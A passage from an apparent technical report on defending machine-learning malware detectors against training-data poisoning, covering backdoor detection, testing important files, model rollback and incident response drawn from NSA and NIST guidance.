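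They therefore train a second detector of the same design on a small set of trusted data and repeat the search. A feature is suspicious if the two detectors respond to it differently. The poisoned feature ranked first in two examples and second in a third, where it scored 0.889 and an unpoisoned feature scored 0.914. Spelter and colleagues call the separation unambiguous, which is too strong for the third example. The defender can then remove records with the suspected trigger and retrain, or disable the neurons that respond to it and briefly retrain the detector on clean data.

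The method needs data the defender can trust and assumes the attacker cannot see inside the model. An attacker who knew about the method could use a trigger that works only when several features change together, which a search through single features might miss. The researchers acknowledge that spreading a trigger over several features can weaken the signal.

*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) proposes a defence that needs no separate clean dataset. It works with any type of model, which would make it easier to use with decision trees, since they have no neurons to disable. The paper reports a lower attack success rate in several settings, with few false positives.

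To test a defence properly, researchers should let the attacker see it and choose poison that gets past it, then measure the damage from the poison that remains. The attacker in Dolejš and colleagues' test did not adapt to their filter, and Bi-Iocane was not tailored to the six defences it survived. McFadden and colleagues gave attackers full access to their hardened malware detectors, but they tested evasion rather than poisoning. Until similar tests exist for poisoning, the reported reductions are best read as results against attackers who don't adapt.

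### Testing the files that matter most

A vendor can keep a list of files whose verdicts should never change without an explanation, such as popular programs, its customers' own software and widespread malware, and test every new model on those files before release. The NSA recommends repeating a model's verification and validation each time the model takes in new data or user feedback.

This test needs few resources, and its result is much clearer than a small change in average accuracy. It would catch an attack that makes a listed program look malicious, because Bi-Iocane and similar attacks change the verdict on the original file. The family check by Shapira and colleagues needed only 4,680 files to catch nearly all attacks on whole families.

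Checking a list of files for changed verdicts after each retraining misses any target that isn't on the list, including new malware and most small developers' products. It also misses backdoors, because the listed malware doesn't contain the trigger. Some verdicts will also change by chance. If each had a 0.1% chance of changing at every retraining, a list of 10,000 files would produce about ten changes to investigate each time.

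### Keeping versions for rollback

If a new model is found to be poisoned, the vendor can return to an older one, provided it has kept that model with its training data, labels and decision threshold. The NSA recommends storing each lasting change to a data item as a new entry with a description of the change. With such a log, a vendor can reconstruct the corpus as it was on any date without keeping a full copy for each date.

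The extracted features take little space to store. A row of 2,568 numbers at four bytes each takes about 10 kilobytes, so the 2,626,000 training files in EMBER2024 take about 27 gigabytes in this form. The original files need far more space, but the vendor must keep them if it wants to rescan them or extract different features later.

Rollback weakens security, because an older model hasn't learned from recent malware. The vendor may need to use signatures or an additional detector to catch that malware. Rollback fails if the poison entered the training data before the oldest saved version was trained, or if nobody can tell when it arrived.

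### What to do after suspected poisoning

The NSA guidance follows the six stages in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and places incident response planning in the last stage, when a system is in operation. For a malware detector, the response could work as follows.

The vendor should stop adding files to the corpus and stop using the suspected model to label new ones. It should also suspend any rule that deletes old files, because those files may be evidence. The product can stay in use, with a manual correction for the affected file.

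To compare model versions, the vendor runs the affected file through every saved model and finds where the verdict changed. If the March model classified it as malicious and the April model classified it as benign, the vendor should first suspect the files added between the two, although older poison may have taken effect only once other data changed. The vendor should also retrain the April model several times on the same data with different random seeds. If the verdict varies, the error may be due to chance.

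To trace an error to its source, the vendor searches the new training files for those most similar to the misclassified one and checks who submitted them, when they arrived and how they got their labels. It then examines the same submitters' other files. To test whether the suspect files caused the error, it can train one model without them and another without an equal number of randomly chosen files. If only the first model gives the right verdict, the suspect files probably caused the error, though this doesn't prove that anyone intended it.

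The vendor removes or relabels the suspected samples and retrains the model from scratch, because unlearning methods often leave some of the damage. It also has to recheck every label the possibly poisoned model assigned and reset the decision threshold on trusted data. Before release, it tests the new model on the affected file, altered copies of that file and the list of important files.

The NSA warns that bad data can compromise the models trained on it and any models built on those. The vendor should therefore notify everyone who received the data, labels or model, and send them the hashes of the affected files, the corrected labels and the dates involved. If the detector flagged a legitimate program, the program's developer needs the same information, because other antivirus companies may have copied the verdict.
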